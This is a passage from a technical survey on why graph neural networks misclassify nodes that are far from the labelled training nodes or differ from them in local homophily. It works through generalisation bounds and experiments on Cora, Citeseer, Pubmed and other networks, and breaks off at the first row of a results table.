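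The theorem compares upper limits on two subgroups' errors, and a higher limit doesn't imply a higher error. In the five-node path, suppose that class B has probability 0 at feature values 0, 6 and 9 and probability 0.1 at 2, which is compatible with c = 0.05. A model that predicts class A everywhere then has an expected error rate of 5 per cent on the near pair and zero on the far pair, although the far pair's limit is higher. The constant c limits only how fast the label probabilities can change, so distance does no harm if they are stable in the direction of the far nodes.

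Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the errors follow the limits. In those experiments, accuracy mostly fell as distance increased. The argument is useful because it identifies distance as a quantity worth measuring.

The limits are also much higher than the errors they bound. Suppose instead that the chance of class B rises from 0 by 0.05 per unit, the fastest rate c allows, and that the model still predicts A everywhere. The chance of an error is then 0 for node 2, 0.1 for node 3, 0.3 for node 4 and 0.45 for node 5. The average is 5 per cent for the near pair and 37.5 per cent for the far pair, whereas the theorem's distance term is 20 and 90 per cent.

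Part of the excess comes from using εₘ, the largest distance in a subgroup, when the error depends on the average distance. The factor K is also unnecessary. At any node, at most one class can beat all the others by more than γ, so ℓᵢ(k) is 1 for every class except possibly one. The label probabilities sum to 1 at both nodes, so the changes cancel except for that one class, and the sum is at most cεₘ for any number of classes. Cora has seven classes, so removing K would make the distance term seven times smaller.

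The term with the weights is looser still. If the weights are too small, no training node can have a margin above γ, so L̂₀(γ) is 1 and the bound is trivially true. Weights large enough to avoid this make the term at least

bL (4εₘ/Bₘ)^(2/L) / N₀^α

whatever the value of γ. For an MLP with two layers and a hidden width of 16, trained on 140 nodes, this is more than 37εₘ/Bₘ. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information once the distance is above roughly 3 per cent of Bₘ. Because α is below ¼, halving the term takes more than sixteen times as many training nodes.

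Ma and colleagues concede that their bounds don't match the performance of real GNNs. They attribute part of the mismatch to the limits of current deep learning theory, since they borrow their treatment of the MLP from earlier work, and they hope to substitute stronger PAC-Bayesian results. A loose bound can still be useful if it ranks subgroups correctly, but experiments have to test whether it does.

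### Which models and subgroups the proof covers

The proof requires a GNN that averages features by a fixed rule and only then applies learned weights. Two popular types, graph convolutional networks (GCNs) and graph attention networks (GATs), don't work this way. GCNs apply learned weights and a nonlinear function between rounds of averaging, and GATs learn how much weight each neighbour gets, so in both, the features that reach the final step depend on training. Ma and colleagues regard SGC and APPNP as special cases of their form. SGC fits well because it averages several times and then applies a single layer. APPNP fits less well because it first runs an MLP on each node's own features and then averages the resulting scores.

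They reply that the argument needs only a limit on how much a model's outputs change when its inputs or weights change slightly. Other researchers have proved such limits for more general GNNs, including GCNs, so extending the argument to them looks feasible. The paper also reports the same pattern in experiments on GCN and GAT.

The near set of a training node consists of the subgroup's nodes within distance εₘ of it. The proof makes the more restrictive assumption that these near sets don't overlap and all have the same size. With nodes 1 and 5 of the path as training nodes, the subgroup of nodes 3 and 4 satisfies this assumption. Node 3 is 2 units from node 1, node 4 is 3 units from node 5, and εₘ is 3, so each training node has one subgroup node in its near set. Adding node 2 to the subgroup breaks the assumption, because node 1 then has two nodes in its near set and node 5 still has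 one.

The assumption of equal, separate near sets also requires the subgroup's size to be a multiple of the training set's size. The main experiments divide 1,000 test nodes into subgroups of 200, while the training sets have 140 nodes on Cora, 120 on Citeseer and 60 on Pubmed. None of these numbers divides evenly into 200, so the assumption cannot hold exactly for any subgroup on these networks.

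Ma and colleagues call the assumption stronger than necessary and keep it for clarity. They think it would be enough for most of the subgroup to have "close representatives" in the training set, in proportion. But a distant subgroup is the least likely to meet even this condition. In the earlier example of a hundred nodes with aggregated features from 0 to 99 and training nodes at 8, 31, 40, 66 and 71, εₘ is 28 for the fifteen most distant nodes, those from 85 to 99. The near set of the node at 71 contains all fifteen, that of the node at 66 contains ten of them, and the other three near sets are empty. The errors on these fifteen nodes depend on how the model behaves around 71, but the theorem compares them with the average loss over all five training nodes, which can be quite different.

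The assumption about networks with large weights has a similar problem, because it nearly assumes for those networks the inequality that the proof derives for the others. Ma and colleagues defend it with a simplified case that has two classes, a single linear layer and one subgroup node for each training node. In this case, the subgroup's loss exceeds the training loss only for certain settings of the weights, and each pair of nodes has its own region of bad settings. If these regions rarely overlap, no setting is bad for many pairs at once, and the assumption holds. The regions are small when the distance between each subgroup node and its training node is much less than the length of the feature vectors. The example therefore supports the assumption much more strongly for near subgroups than for far ones.

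The assumption that the labels are independent is less of a worry. It may fail in a social network, where friends can share circumstances that the features don't record, but Ma and colleagues expect it to hold approximately when the aggregated features carry a lot of information about the labels. The key inequality would still hold if the labels were dependent, because it concerns expected losses. Only the allowance for chance in the training labels would have to be larger.

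### One relation between features and labels

The functions ηₖ are the same for every node, so two nodes with identical aggregated features have identical label probabilities, wherever they are in the network and whatever their neighbours' labels. The theorem therefore covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

The A node and the B node in the earlier example both averaged to 4, although their own features were 0 and 12. If the training set contains A nodes like that one and the subgroup consists of B nodes like the other, the distance is 0 and the distance term adds nothing to the bound. Yet a model that has learned to predict A at 4 misclassifies the whole subgroup. Mao and colleagues later added a term for differences in local homophily to a bound of this type.

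Ma and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't require linked nodes to have the same label. A model can have low error on a network in which most links join different classes, as long as the test nodes' aggregated features are close to those of some training nodes. This is consistent with the restriction above, because the theorem allows an unusual pattern of links as long as the pattern doesn't differ between the training set and the subgroup.

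### What later bounds change

Two later results remove some of these restrictions, but neither compares subgroups. Tang and Liu (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification*, study a node that joins the network after training, such as a new user of a social network. They treat features, labels and links as random and allow existing nodes to depend on each other. Their theorems cover one- and two-layer GCNs.

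Their bound on the newcomer's expected loss starts from the training loss and adds a term for model complexity, much as in other PAC-Bayesian bounds. It also adds penalties for shift. One measures how far the distribution of the newcomer's features and label is from those of the existing nodes. Another measures how much the newcomer's links differ from those of an existing node picked at random. A third measures how strongly the existing nodes depend on each other. The two-layer version has an extra term that vanishes in large networks only if the links have a suitable pattern, such as a few hubs linked to almost every node and few links among the rest.

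These penalties use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. If the training nodes all have the feature 0, a newcomer certain to have the feature 2 and one certain to have the feature 9 are both at total variation distance 1. The bound therefore has no term for how near or far a subgroup is. Tang and Liu also assume that a newcomer's links are independent of its features and label, which rules out homophily among newcomers. Their result concerns one overall risk, the expected loss of whichever node arrives next. The penalty for links suggests that newcomers with unusual links have a weaker guarantee, but turning that into a comparison between groups would take further work.

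Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport*, keep the transductive setting but make the training–test split the only source of randomness. They measure distance in the features that the trained GNN has learned, so their approach isn't limited to models with a fixed averaging rule. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. In the five-node path, using the averaged features, the Wasserstein distance from node 1 is 1 to the pair of nodes 2 and 3, and 7.5 to the pair of nodes 4 and 5. Because these distances are averages, one remote node no longer sets the value for its subgroup.

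Their main theorem bounds the gap between the test error and the training margin loss. The main term is a sum over classes, divided by γ. Each class contributes the Wasserstein distance between its training and test nodes, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the classifier's margin changes with the features. Smaller terms account for differences in class proportions and randomness in the split.

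Park and colleagues tested whether this limit tracks real errors on nine datasets and five architectures: SGC, GCN, GCNII, GAT and GraphSAGE. For each combination they trained 18 versions, with 1 to 32 layers of averaging and one, two or four layers in the classifier. They computed the rank correlation between the limit and the actual gap, which is 1 if the limit puts the 18 versions in the right order. An estimate of the limit that uses only training labels had a positive correlation in 44 of the 45 combinations, and at least 0.7 in 31. A general PAC-Bayesian bound from 2014 had a negative correlation in 33, so its ranking was usually closer to the reverse of the right order. The test didn't include the 2021 theorem, but the result is a reason to distrust complexity terms of that kind.

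This test ranks models, but the subgroup question is which nodes a single model gets wrong. The main theorem doesn't answer that question because it covers the whole test set under a random split. A second theorem in the same paper comes closer, because it holds for any split. It bounds the gap by the Wasserstein distance between all training and all test features, again multiplied by a steepness and divided by γ. Its proof doesn't require the test set to contain every unlabelled node, so the bound also holds for a subgroup. The theorem also doesn't assume smooth label probabilities or equal near sets.

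Because the test labels are unknown, the steepness calculation has to allow for every possible label at each test node. If a test node almost coincides with a training node but might have a different label, the steepness becomes enormous. If the two coincide, like nodes 1 and 2 in the path, the ratio has zero in its denominator. In the same test of 45 combinations, this strict version had a negative correlation in 12. When Park and colleagues replaced the maximum with the 90th percentile, the correlation was at least 0.7 in 34, but the result is then an estimate, not a guaranteed limit.

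For SGC on a connected network, they also prove an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between any two sets of nodes. With more rounds of averaging, this limit falls towards a level set by the difference in the nodes' degrees. More averaging can therefore bring a far subgroup closer to the training set without any new labels, but it also brings different classes closer together. On Cora, the distance between confidently classified training nodes of one class and test nodes assigned to another fell from 0.182 after one round to 0.055 after 32, while the classifier's steepness rose from 440 to 1,603.

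The same trade-off applies to cKεₘ, which is unchanged when every aggregated feature is halved, because εₘ halves and c doubles. A distance of 2 may therefore correspond to different levels of risk in different networks, or after different numbers of averaging rounds. The theory supports comparing distances between subgroups of the same network under the same averaging rule, but experiments have to show whether the more distant subgroups have lower accuracy.

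## Do nodes far from the training set get worse predictions?

In most published experiments, nodes far from the training set do get worse predictions, although the size of the effect depends on the network, the model and the number of labels. Ma and colleagues tested the prediction from their bound on an MLP and four GNNs common in 2021 (GCN, GAT, SGC and APPNP). On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, they ran 40 trials for each model, each with a new random draw of 20 training nodes per class, 500 validation nodes for early stopping and 1,000 test nodes.

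### Five subgroups by distance

Ma and colleagues first divided the nodes into five subgroups by the distance of their aggregated features from the training set, so εₘ in their theorem increases with each subgroup. Accuracy tended to fall from the nearest subgroup to the farthest for every GNN on every network, except for APPNP on Cora. Results were similar on two networks of Amazon products that customers buy together.

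The decline therefore also appears in GCN and GAT, which the theorem doesn't cover. The distance formula uses two rounds of averaging, so it is a poor match for APPNP, which spreads its scores well beyond two links. That might explain the exception on Cora, though Ma and colleagues don't explain it.

Sorting the test nodes by shortest-path distance produced a similar decline. Sorting them by centrality, meaning how well connected or centrally placed a node is, produced a steady decline in only a few combinations of model and network.

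### Why the MLP declines too

An MLP doesn't use links, yet its accuracy also fell as either distance grew. Ma and colleagues suspected that linked nodes in these networks have similar original features. A test node close to the training set in the network would then also resemble a training node in those features, which are the MLP's only input.

To test this, they added independent noise to every node's features:

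X̃ = X + 5 (‖X‖ / ‖U‖) U

Here U is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. Ma and colleagues describe the noise as slightly larger than the features, but the formula makes it five times as large. With noisy features, the MLP's decline disappeared on Cora and Pubmed and became less sharp on Citeseer. The decline remained for all four GNNs on all three networks.

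GNNs can still classify nodes under so much noise because they average over neighbours. The noise on each node is independent, so averaging over a node and eight neighbours cuts the noise to a third, while whatever the neighbours have in common survives. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the features of the Amazon Computers network with random numbers. On macro-F1, an average of per-class scores with a maximum of 1, a GCN scored 0.859 with the random features and 0.853 with the real ones. Logistic regression, which doesn't use links, fell from 0.833 with the real features to 0.079 with the random ones.

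The noise test supports the explanation for the MLP, but it is weaker evidence about the GNNs because the noise also makes distance depend on a node's number of neighbours. A node with few neighbours keeps more of its noise after averaging, so it ends up farther from every training node. Some of the remaining decline may therefore come from the number of neighbours, regardless of where the training set lies.

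### Large networks and ties in shortest-path distance

Ma and colleagues also tested a GCN, an MLP and GraphSAGE, another common GNN, on two much larger networks, OGBN-Arxiv, whose nodes are papers, and OGBN-Products, whose nodes are products. With more test nodes available, they used 20 subgroups instead of five. Accuracy again fell as aggregated-feature distance from the training set increased. When they added noise, this decline disappeared for the MLP but largely remained for the GNNs.

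Shortest-path distance was much less informative on these networks. In OGBN-Arxiv, more than half of all nodes are in the training set, and most test nodes are one link from a training node. Most of the 20 subgroups were therefore random samples of these one-link nodes and had the same expected accuracy, and accuracy dropped only in the last two.

OGBN-Products has a smaller share of training nodes, but more than 60 per cent of its test nodes are still one link from a training node. Accuracy on this dataset fell in steps, dropping each time the subgroups reached nodes one link farther away. Shortest-path distance still predicts errors on such networks, but only for the minority of nodes more than one link away.

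### Moving the labels

Ma and colleagues varied the positions of the training nodes in the network but kept 20 per class. They chose one class as dominant and drew 15 of its nodes from the most central tenth of the network and five from the rest. For every other class, they drew 15 from the least central tenth and five from the rest.

They then measured each class's false positive rate, which is the share of nodes from other classes that the model assigns to that class. Compared with an even random draw, the biased draw raised the dominant class's false positive rate much more for the GNNs than for the MLP. This held for almost all choices of network, dominant class and centrality measure.

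This fits their prediction that training nodes close to many test nodes pull predictions towards their own class, because averaging brings central nodes close to many test nodes. The experiment changes two things at once, making one class's training nodes central and the other classes' peripheral, and this split is more extreme than a random draw is likely to produce. It also measures errors by class, not by distance. Still, it shows that moving the labels changes which nodes a GNN gets wrong, even when the network and the number of labels stay the same.

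### Distortion

Aggregated-feature distance and shortest-path distance gave similar results on the small networks, which suggests that a GNN's internal features roughly follow distances in the network. In *On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks*, Su and Wu (2024) built a theory of how closely the features follow these distances. They call this closeness topology awareness and measure it by distortion, a concept from geometry.

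Let d(u, v) be the number of links between nodes u and v, and d′(u, v) the distance between the features that the GNN computes for them. The GNN has distortion α if some positive constant r satisfies, for every pair of nodes,

r d(u, v) ≤ d′(u, v) ≤ α r d(u, v)

This α is unrelated to the exponent in the 2021 theorem. The smallest possible value is 1, meaning the features reproduce the network distances exactly, up to a change of scale. Low distortion therefore means high topology awareness.

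In the path of five nodes, two rounds of averaging give the features 0, 0.67, 2.67, 5.67 and 7.5. Nodes 1 and 2 are one link apart and differ by 0.67, and nodes 3 and 4 are one link apart and differ by 3. The lowest ratio of feature distance to links for any pair is therefore 0.67 and the highest is 3, so the distortion is 3 divided by 0.67, or 4.5. After a single round, nodes 1 and 2 have the same feature, so the distortion is not finite.

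Su and Wu define a subgroup's distance from the training set, written here as dₘ, in the same way as εₘ, except that they count links. In their Theorem 1, R₀ and Rₘ are the average losses on the training set and on the subgroup:

Rₘ ≤ R₀ + O(α dₘ)

The proof pairs each test node with its closest training node. Distortion limits how far apart their features can be, and the final classifier and the loss function change only gradually, so the predictions can't differ much either. The proof also assumes that labels change gradually with the features. This is a strong condition for class labels, because it means two nodes of different classes can't have nearly the same features.

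Theorem 2 compares two subgroups near the training set, one at distance d_N and the other at a greater distance d_F. If the training loss is small, there is a constant κ such that

d_F ≥ ακ d_N implies R_F ≥ R_N

So if one subgroup is sufficiently many times farther away than the other, its loss is at least as high.

### Does more topology awareness mean more unfairness?

Su and Wu conclude that greater topology awareness can improve generalisation but also increases the potential for accuracy disparities, though their theorems support a weaker conclusion.

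Theorem 2 shows which of two subgroups has the higher loss, but not how much higher. Lower distortion reduces the threshold ακ, so the ordering applies to more pairs of subgroups. But lower distortion may also make the gaps smaller, because by Theorem 1 it tightens the limit on every subgroup's loss, most of all for distant subgroups.

Suppose the training loss is zero and each link of distance from the training set raises the loss by at least 0.02 and at most 0.04α. One subgroup is one link away, and another is four links away.

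| Distortion α | Loss at one link | Loss at four links | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.30 |

Lower distortion raises the smallest possible gap and lowers the largest. At the same scale r, a more topology-aware GNN therefore has a more predictable gap, which may be wider or narrower than a less aware GNN's.

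The minimum rate of increase is also doubtful. Su and Wu derive it from the smoothness of the loss, the classifier and the labels, but smoothness only limits how fast a function can rise, and a smooth function can be flat. If every node within four links of a training node has the same class as that node, and the model confidently predicts that class for all of them, the loss is as low at four links as at one. The minimum rate is then zero, no finite κ exists and Theorem 2 gives no information.

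The proof also uses the farthest node's distance for every node in the farther subgroup, which overstates the subgroup's minimum loss. This doesn't matter when all nodes in a subgroup are the same number of links from the training set, as in Su and Wu's experiments.

### Thirty training sets

Su and Wu tested GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GCNII, a GNN that feeds each node's initial features back in at every layer. They first grouped nodes by their distance from the training set, up to five links, and found that feature distance rose almost linearly with the number of links. They took this as a sign of low distortion, but the evidence is indirect because distortion depends on the most extreme pair of nodes, and group averages don't show such pairs. In the path above, the feature distances from node 1 also rise fairly steadily (0.67, 2.67, 5.67 and 7.5), yet the distortion is 4.5.

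On Cora and Coauthor CS, a network that links researchers who have written papers together, accuracy tended to fall with each additional link between a node and the training set. Results on Citeseer, OGBN-Arxiv and CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, were consistent with this pattern.

They then varied the training set by drawing five nodes per class at random 30 times, and ranked the draws by their distance to the rest of the network. The accuracies below, in per cent, are separate averages over the ten farthest and the ten closest draws.

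| Model | Cora, farthest | Cora, closest | Citeseer, farthest | Citeseer, closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 65.42 | 71.40 | 59.72 | 62.93 |
| GAT | 68.03 | 73.52 | 56.78 | 64.63 |
| GraphSAGE | 67.61 | 72.60 | 58.52 | 63.03 |
| GCNII | 61.42 | 72.18 | 55.46 | 63.23 |

The ten middle draws had intermediate accuracy in all eight cases. The advantage of the closest draws ranged from 3 points for GCN on Citeseer to 11 for GCNII on Cora. These figures compare overall accuracy, so they show that a remote training set lowers the average, but they don't measure the gap between near and far nodes within one draw.

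A separate experiment by Su and Wu gives an idea of that gap. They labelled a random 0.5 per cent of nodes, as the baseline for their own label-selection method, and compared accuracy at distances of one to five links from the labelled nodes. The difference between the best and worst distance was 12 to 16 points on Cora and 15 to 17 on Coauthor CS, depending on the model. It was only 3 to 4 points on CoraFull, but the models classified only about a tenth of the nodes there correctly, so no group could be far ahead of another. These differences don't show whether accuracy fell with distance, because the best group could be farther away than the worst.

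### Closeness to all the labelled nodes

Both aggregated-feature distance and shortest-path distance consider only the closest training node. Han and colleagues argued that the others matter too and proposed the label proximity score, which adds up a node's closeness to every labelled node:

LPS = P T 1, where P = (I − (1 − t)Ã)⁻¹

Each link's weight in Ã is 1 divided by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees. T marks the labelled nodes, 1 is a column of ones, and t is a number between 0 and 1. Each entry of P is the sum of the contributions of all routes between two nodes. A route's contribution is multiplied by 1 − t for every link in it, so longer routes count for less.

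In the five-node path with t = ½ and node 1 labelled, the scores of nodes 2 to 5 are about 0.44, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01. If node 5 is also labelled, node 3's score doubles to 0.24. Its shortest-path distance to the nearest labelled node stays at two links, because nodes 1 and 5 are both two links away.

Han and colleagues compared the label proximity score with degree and shortest-path distance on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They used GCN, APPNP and label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the links and doesn't use features. They divided the test nodes into up to seven groups by each measure. Accuracy tended to rise with degree and fall with shortest-path distance, but not consistently. Degree mattered little for APPNP, and shortest-path distance worked poorly on Citeseer. Accuracy rose with the label proximity score for every network and model, and they concluded that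 this score correlates much more strongly with accuracy than the other two measures do.

Their own figures qualify that conclusion. One of their measures of bias is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, weighted by group size, and a larger value means that a grouping separates well-predicted from badly predicted nodes more sharply. In percentage points:

| Model and network | Label proximity score | Degree | Shortest-path distance |
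|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| APPNP, Cora | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Label propagation, Cora | 13.8 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| APPNP, Citeseer | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Label propagation, Citeseer | 23.4 | 13.7 | 7.4 |

The label proximity score separates nodes best on Cora and for label propagation. For the two GNNs on Citeseer, it separates them worst and degree separates them best. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size. The score's groups cover equal ranges of values, and Han and colleagues removed extreme scores and merged groups with few nodes. The standard deviation also doesn't measure whether accuracy rises steadily, which is what they claim when they call the score consistent.

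The score also depends on degree. Rearranging the formula shows that a node's score is the square root of its degree multiplied by a measure of how often a random walk from that node visits labelled nodes. If walks from two nodes visit labelled nodes equally often, the node with more neighbours scores higher. Some of the score's success may therefore come from degree.

Label propagation has the largest spread, which fits its design. A node with no path to a labelled node receives no information, whereas a GNN can still use that node's features.

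### Newer models, scarce labels and unreachable nodes

These experiments only use GNNs from 2020 or earlier. Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the pattern less directly, by studying label scarcity and the limits on how far information travels in a network.

During training, a two-layer GNN uses only the labelled nodes and the nodes within two links of them. According to *Normalize Then Propagate* (2025), these make up 61.4 per cent of the nodes in Cora but only 32.8 per cent in Citeseer under the usual fixed training set. The paper calls the rest "remote nodes". They don't affect the weights that the model later uses to classify them.

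Long-range models still have a limit. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) describes an artificial task in which a model trained on distances of up to ten links must copy the label of a node a given number of links away. The accuracy of one long-range model, Stable-ChebNet, fell from 95.36 per cent at 20 links to 20.04 per cent at 21, just beyond its range. The distance in this task is to the information a prediction needs, not to the training set. The result would matter for ordinary node classification only where a node's useful neighbours are that far away.

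*Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the question to networks with several types of node, such as films and actors. Degree did not track accuracy well there, but a new score, HLID, generally did. Accuracy varied less between nodes as the share of labelled nodes grew, which the paper attributes to shorter paths from each node to a labelled one. Han and colleagues gave the same explanation for the weaker effect they found at high labelling rates.

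Accuracy with few labels is still low on large networks. *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching for Few-Shot Graph Learning* (2026) reports that with three labels per class, a GCN was 70.72 per cent accurate on Cora and 39.83 per cent on OGBN-Arxiv. LLaGA and GraphGPT, which use language models, reached roughly 30 per cent on OGBN-Arxiv. These are averages, and OGBN-Arxiv has 40 classes, so the low figures don't show that distance from the training set reduces accuracy.

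Scarce labels do little harm to a GCN in some networks. When Subedi and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the training labels on Amazon Computers, the GCN's score fell only from 0.853 to 0.835, while logistic regression's fell from 0.833 to 0.775. Products in this network have dozens of neighbours on average, and about 1,100 labels remained, so most nodes were probably still close to a labelled one.

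Some nodes have no path to any labelled node. *Wide & Deep Learning for Node Classification* (Chen, Yang and Jiang, 2025) compares the errors of a two-layer GCN and a 64-layer GCNII on Cora. The GCNII misclassified far fewer low-degree nodes, many of which have no path to the training set. For two nodes that link only to each other, 64 layers bring in no more information than one, so the improvement on such nodes must come from better use of their features.

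Chen and colleagues attribute much of GCNII's strength to dropout, which switches off a random part of the model's input at each training step. Without dropout, its accuracy on Cora fell from over 85 per cent to 82. Su and Wu trained GCNII with two hidden layers and no dropout, and it lost more accuracy on Cora than their other models when the training set was distant. This 11-point loss may be due as much to how they trained it as to distance.

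## What if a node's neighbourhood follows a different pattern from the training nodes'?

Ma and colleagues' bound assumes that nodes with the same aggregated features have the same label probabilities, so it doesn't cover concept shift. Mao and colleagues replace that assumption with a model in which some nodes link mostly to their own class and others mostly to other classes. Averaging over neighbours then moves the two sets of nodes in opposite directions.

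### A random network with two patterns

The model is a random network with two classes, A and B. A node's features are normally distributed around its class mean, and ρ is the distance between the two class means. A node links to each member of its own class with probability p and to each member of the other class with probability q. Homophilic nodes have p above q and heterophilic nodes have q above p, but p + q is the same for all nodes. With classes of equal size, both kinds therefore have the same number of neighbours on average, and a node's expected local homophily is h = p/(p + q).

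Before averaging, the homophilic and heterophilic members of a class have the same distribution of features. Averaging over neighbours, without the node itself, separates their means by ρ times the difference in homophily. Suppose class A has a mean of 0 and class B a mean of 12, and that h is 0.8 for homophilic nodes and 0.2 for heterophilic ones. The expected aggregated features are then:

| | Class A | Class B |
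|---|---|---|
| Homophilic nodes | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Heterophilic nodes | 9.6 | 2.4 |

An aggregated feature of 2.4 is typical of both a homophilic A node and a heterophilic B node. Suppose the classes are equally common and the aggregated features have a standard deviation σ of 4 around these means. By Bayes' rule, a node at 2.4 belongs to class A with probability 0.83 if it is homophilic and 0.17 if it is heterophilic, a difference known as concept shift.

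More labels do not remove this conflict. Mao and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the aggregated features of small random networks, using every label. In one setting its accuracy was 74.68 per cent on homophilic nodes alone and 79.64 per cent on heterophilic nodes alone, but 60.84 per cent on both together, because no single linear rule suited both patterns.

### From homophily to a bound

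Their first lemma limits how much the label probabilities of two nodes u and v can differ when both have the same aggregated features f:

|P(A | f, u) − P(A | f, v)| ≤ ρ² |hᵤ − hᵥ| / (√(2π) σ)

Mao and colleagues take this to mean that nodes with similar homophily probably share a class, "and vice versa". The converse doesn't follow, because an upper limit on a difference is no evidence that the difference is large. In the random network, the exact log odds of class A are

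(2h − 1) ρ m / σ²

where m is how far f lies from the midpoint between the class means, on A's side. At the midpoint m is zero, so both classes are equally likely whatever the node's homophily.

The formula also shows that the size of a homophily difference matters less than whether the two nodes are on opposite sides of one half. At 2.4, nodes with homophily 0.9 and 0.6 belong to class A with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.63, so A is the better guess for both. Nodes with homophily 0.6 and 0.4 differ by less, but their probabilities are 0.63 and 0.37, so the better guess changes. The lemma also can't hold for every f, because far enough from both class means, the two probabilities approach 1 and 0 even if the homophilies are just above and just below one half. Such extreme values are rare, so this is a minor flaw.

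The bound on a subgroup's error keeps the form of the 2021 theorem, but the distance term cKεₘ becomes

Kρ / (√(2π) σ) × (εₘ + ρ |h₀ − hₘ|)

where h₀ and hₘ are the homophily levels of the training set and the subgroup. If every subgroup node has the same aggregated features as some training node, εₘ is zero, but the homophily part remains.

The new bound is no tighter than the old one. It keeps the assumptions about equal near sets and networks with large weights. In the example with a homophilic training set and a heterophilic subgroup, the homophily part of the bound alone is about 17, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also assigns the training set a single homophily level, although a random draw from a mixed network contains both patterns. The theorem can therefore help researchers choose what to measure, but not predict how large the gap will be.

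### A formula for a single node

Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, work out the prediction itself for a very simple GNN. It adds each node's features to those of its neighbours and multiplies the sum by a set of weights. There are two classes. Every training node has degree d and local homophily h, and the weights give each training node a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A test node with the same degree and local homophily h + α then gets these scores:

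own class: 1 + b₁α  other class: −b₁α  where b₁ = d / (1 + d(2h − 1))

The formula comes from counting. Suppose d is 10 and h is 0.8. A training node then has eight neighbours of its own class and two of the other. Counting the node itself, the net count for its class is 1 + 8 − 2 = 7, and training scales the weights so that a count of 7 gives a score difference of 1. A test node with homophily 0.6 has a net count of 1 + 6 − 4 = 3, so its scores differ by 3/7. They are 0.71 for its own class and 0.29 for the other, and the prediction is correct. A test node with homophily 0.3 has a net count of 1 + 3 − 7 = −3, so the two scores are reversed and the prediction is wrong.

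If the training nodes instead have homophily 0.2, their net count is 1 + 2 − 8 = −5, and training turns the rule round. The same two test nodes then get the opposite results:

| Test node's local homophily | Scores after training at 0.8 | Scores after training at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.71 and 0.29, correct | 0.20 and 0.80, wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.29 and 0.71, wrong | 0.80 and 0.20, correct |

Loveland and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as a node's local homophily moves away from that of the network. In their formula the scores change steadily, but the predicted class changes only where the net count crosses zero, at a homophily of 0.45 for nodes of degree 10. Training at a homophily of 0.6 or 0.95 would therefore produce errors on the same nodes. As in the random network, the prediction depends on which side of a threshold near one half the node's local homophily falls.

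They also analyse a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from the sum over its neighbours, as many models for heterophilic networks do. The formula is the same except that d²(2h − 1)/(1 + d²(2h − 1)²) replaces b₁. They find that this replacement is often much smaller in magnitude than b₁, so these models should have smaller gaps. At degree 10 and homophily 0.2, its magnitude is 1.62, compared with 2 for b₁. But at homophily 0.8 it is 1.62, compared with 1.43 for b₁, so the separate design is slightly more sensitive there.

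In tests on artificial networks of 5,000 nodes, GNNs without such designs did worst on nodes whose homophily was far from the network's. The gap narrowed when more nodes had randomly chosen homophily levels, which gave the training set examples from the whole range. On Cora and Coauthor CS, GNNs did better than an MLP on homophilic nodes but worse on the most heterophilic ones. Their advantage in F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, fell by nearly 0.6 between the two groups.

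### Testing both kinds of difference

Mao and colleagues tested their account on Pubmed and OGBN-Arxiv, where most nodes are homophilic, and on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages where most are heterophilic. They matched each test node to the training node with the closest aggregated features, then added the feature distance between the two to the difference in their homophily, measured over two links. They divided the test nodes into five equal groups by this sum. Accuracy fell clearly from the group with the smallest sums to the group with the largest for GCN, SGC, GAT, GCNII and GPR-GNN, a model that learns how much weight to give each round of averaging.

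Neither quantity alone worked as well as their sum. With distance alone, accuracy showed no clear trend across the first three groups for GCN, SGC and GAT on the two heterophilic networks. With homophily difference alone, it showed no clear trend across those groups on any of the four networks. The sum is still a crude measure, because a homophily difference cannot exceed 1 but the distance depends on the scale of the features, so their relative weight in the sum varies between networks.

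On Pubmed and OGBN-Arxiv, two models that don't use links when they predict did better than GCN on nodes with homophily below 0.4, while GCN did better on homophilic nodes. The two models were an ordinary MLP and GLNN, an MLP that learns to reproduce a GNN's predictions. On the heterophilic networks the reverse was often true, although the ordinary MLP was worse than GCN throughout Chameleon.

Mao and colleagues tested this more directly by adding links. On Cora, they added links between classes, either only among the training nodes or only among chosen test nodes, and trained a new GCN on each altered network. The largest additions lowered the homophily of the altered nodes to about 0.2. Accuracy generally fell as they added links, in both cases. On Squirrel, they added links within classes, and accuracy again generally fell. Those links raised homophily, so low homophily cannot explain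 the drop, but a mismatch between training and test nodes can.

Deeper GNNs did better than GCN mainly on nodes with the less common pattern, and did slightly worse on the rest. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the larger neighbourhoods that deeper models use. When they counted neighbours further away, the difference in homophily between a minority test node and its closest training node shrank.

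### Training on one pattern and testing on the other

They isolated the mismatch with a split that trains and validates only on majority nodes, which have the network's more common pattern, and tests only on minority nodes. On Pubmed, for example, the training set has 12,466 homophilic nodes and the test set has 4,134 minority nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first row is for a GCN on a random split of the same size.

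| Model | Pubmed | OGBN-Arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.18 | 72.99 | 58.09 | 75.09 |
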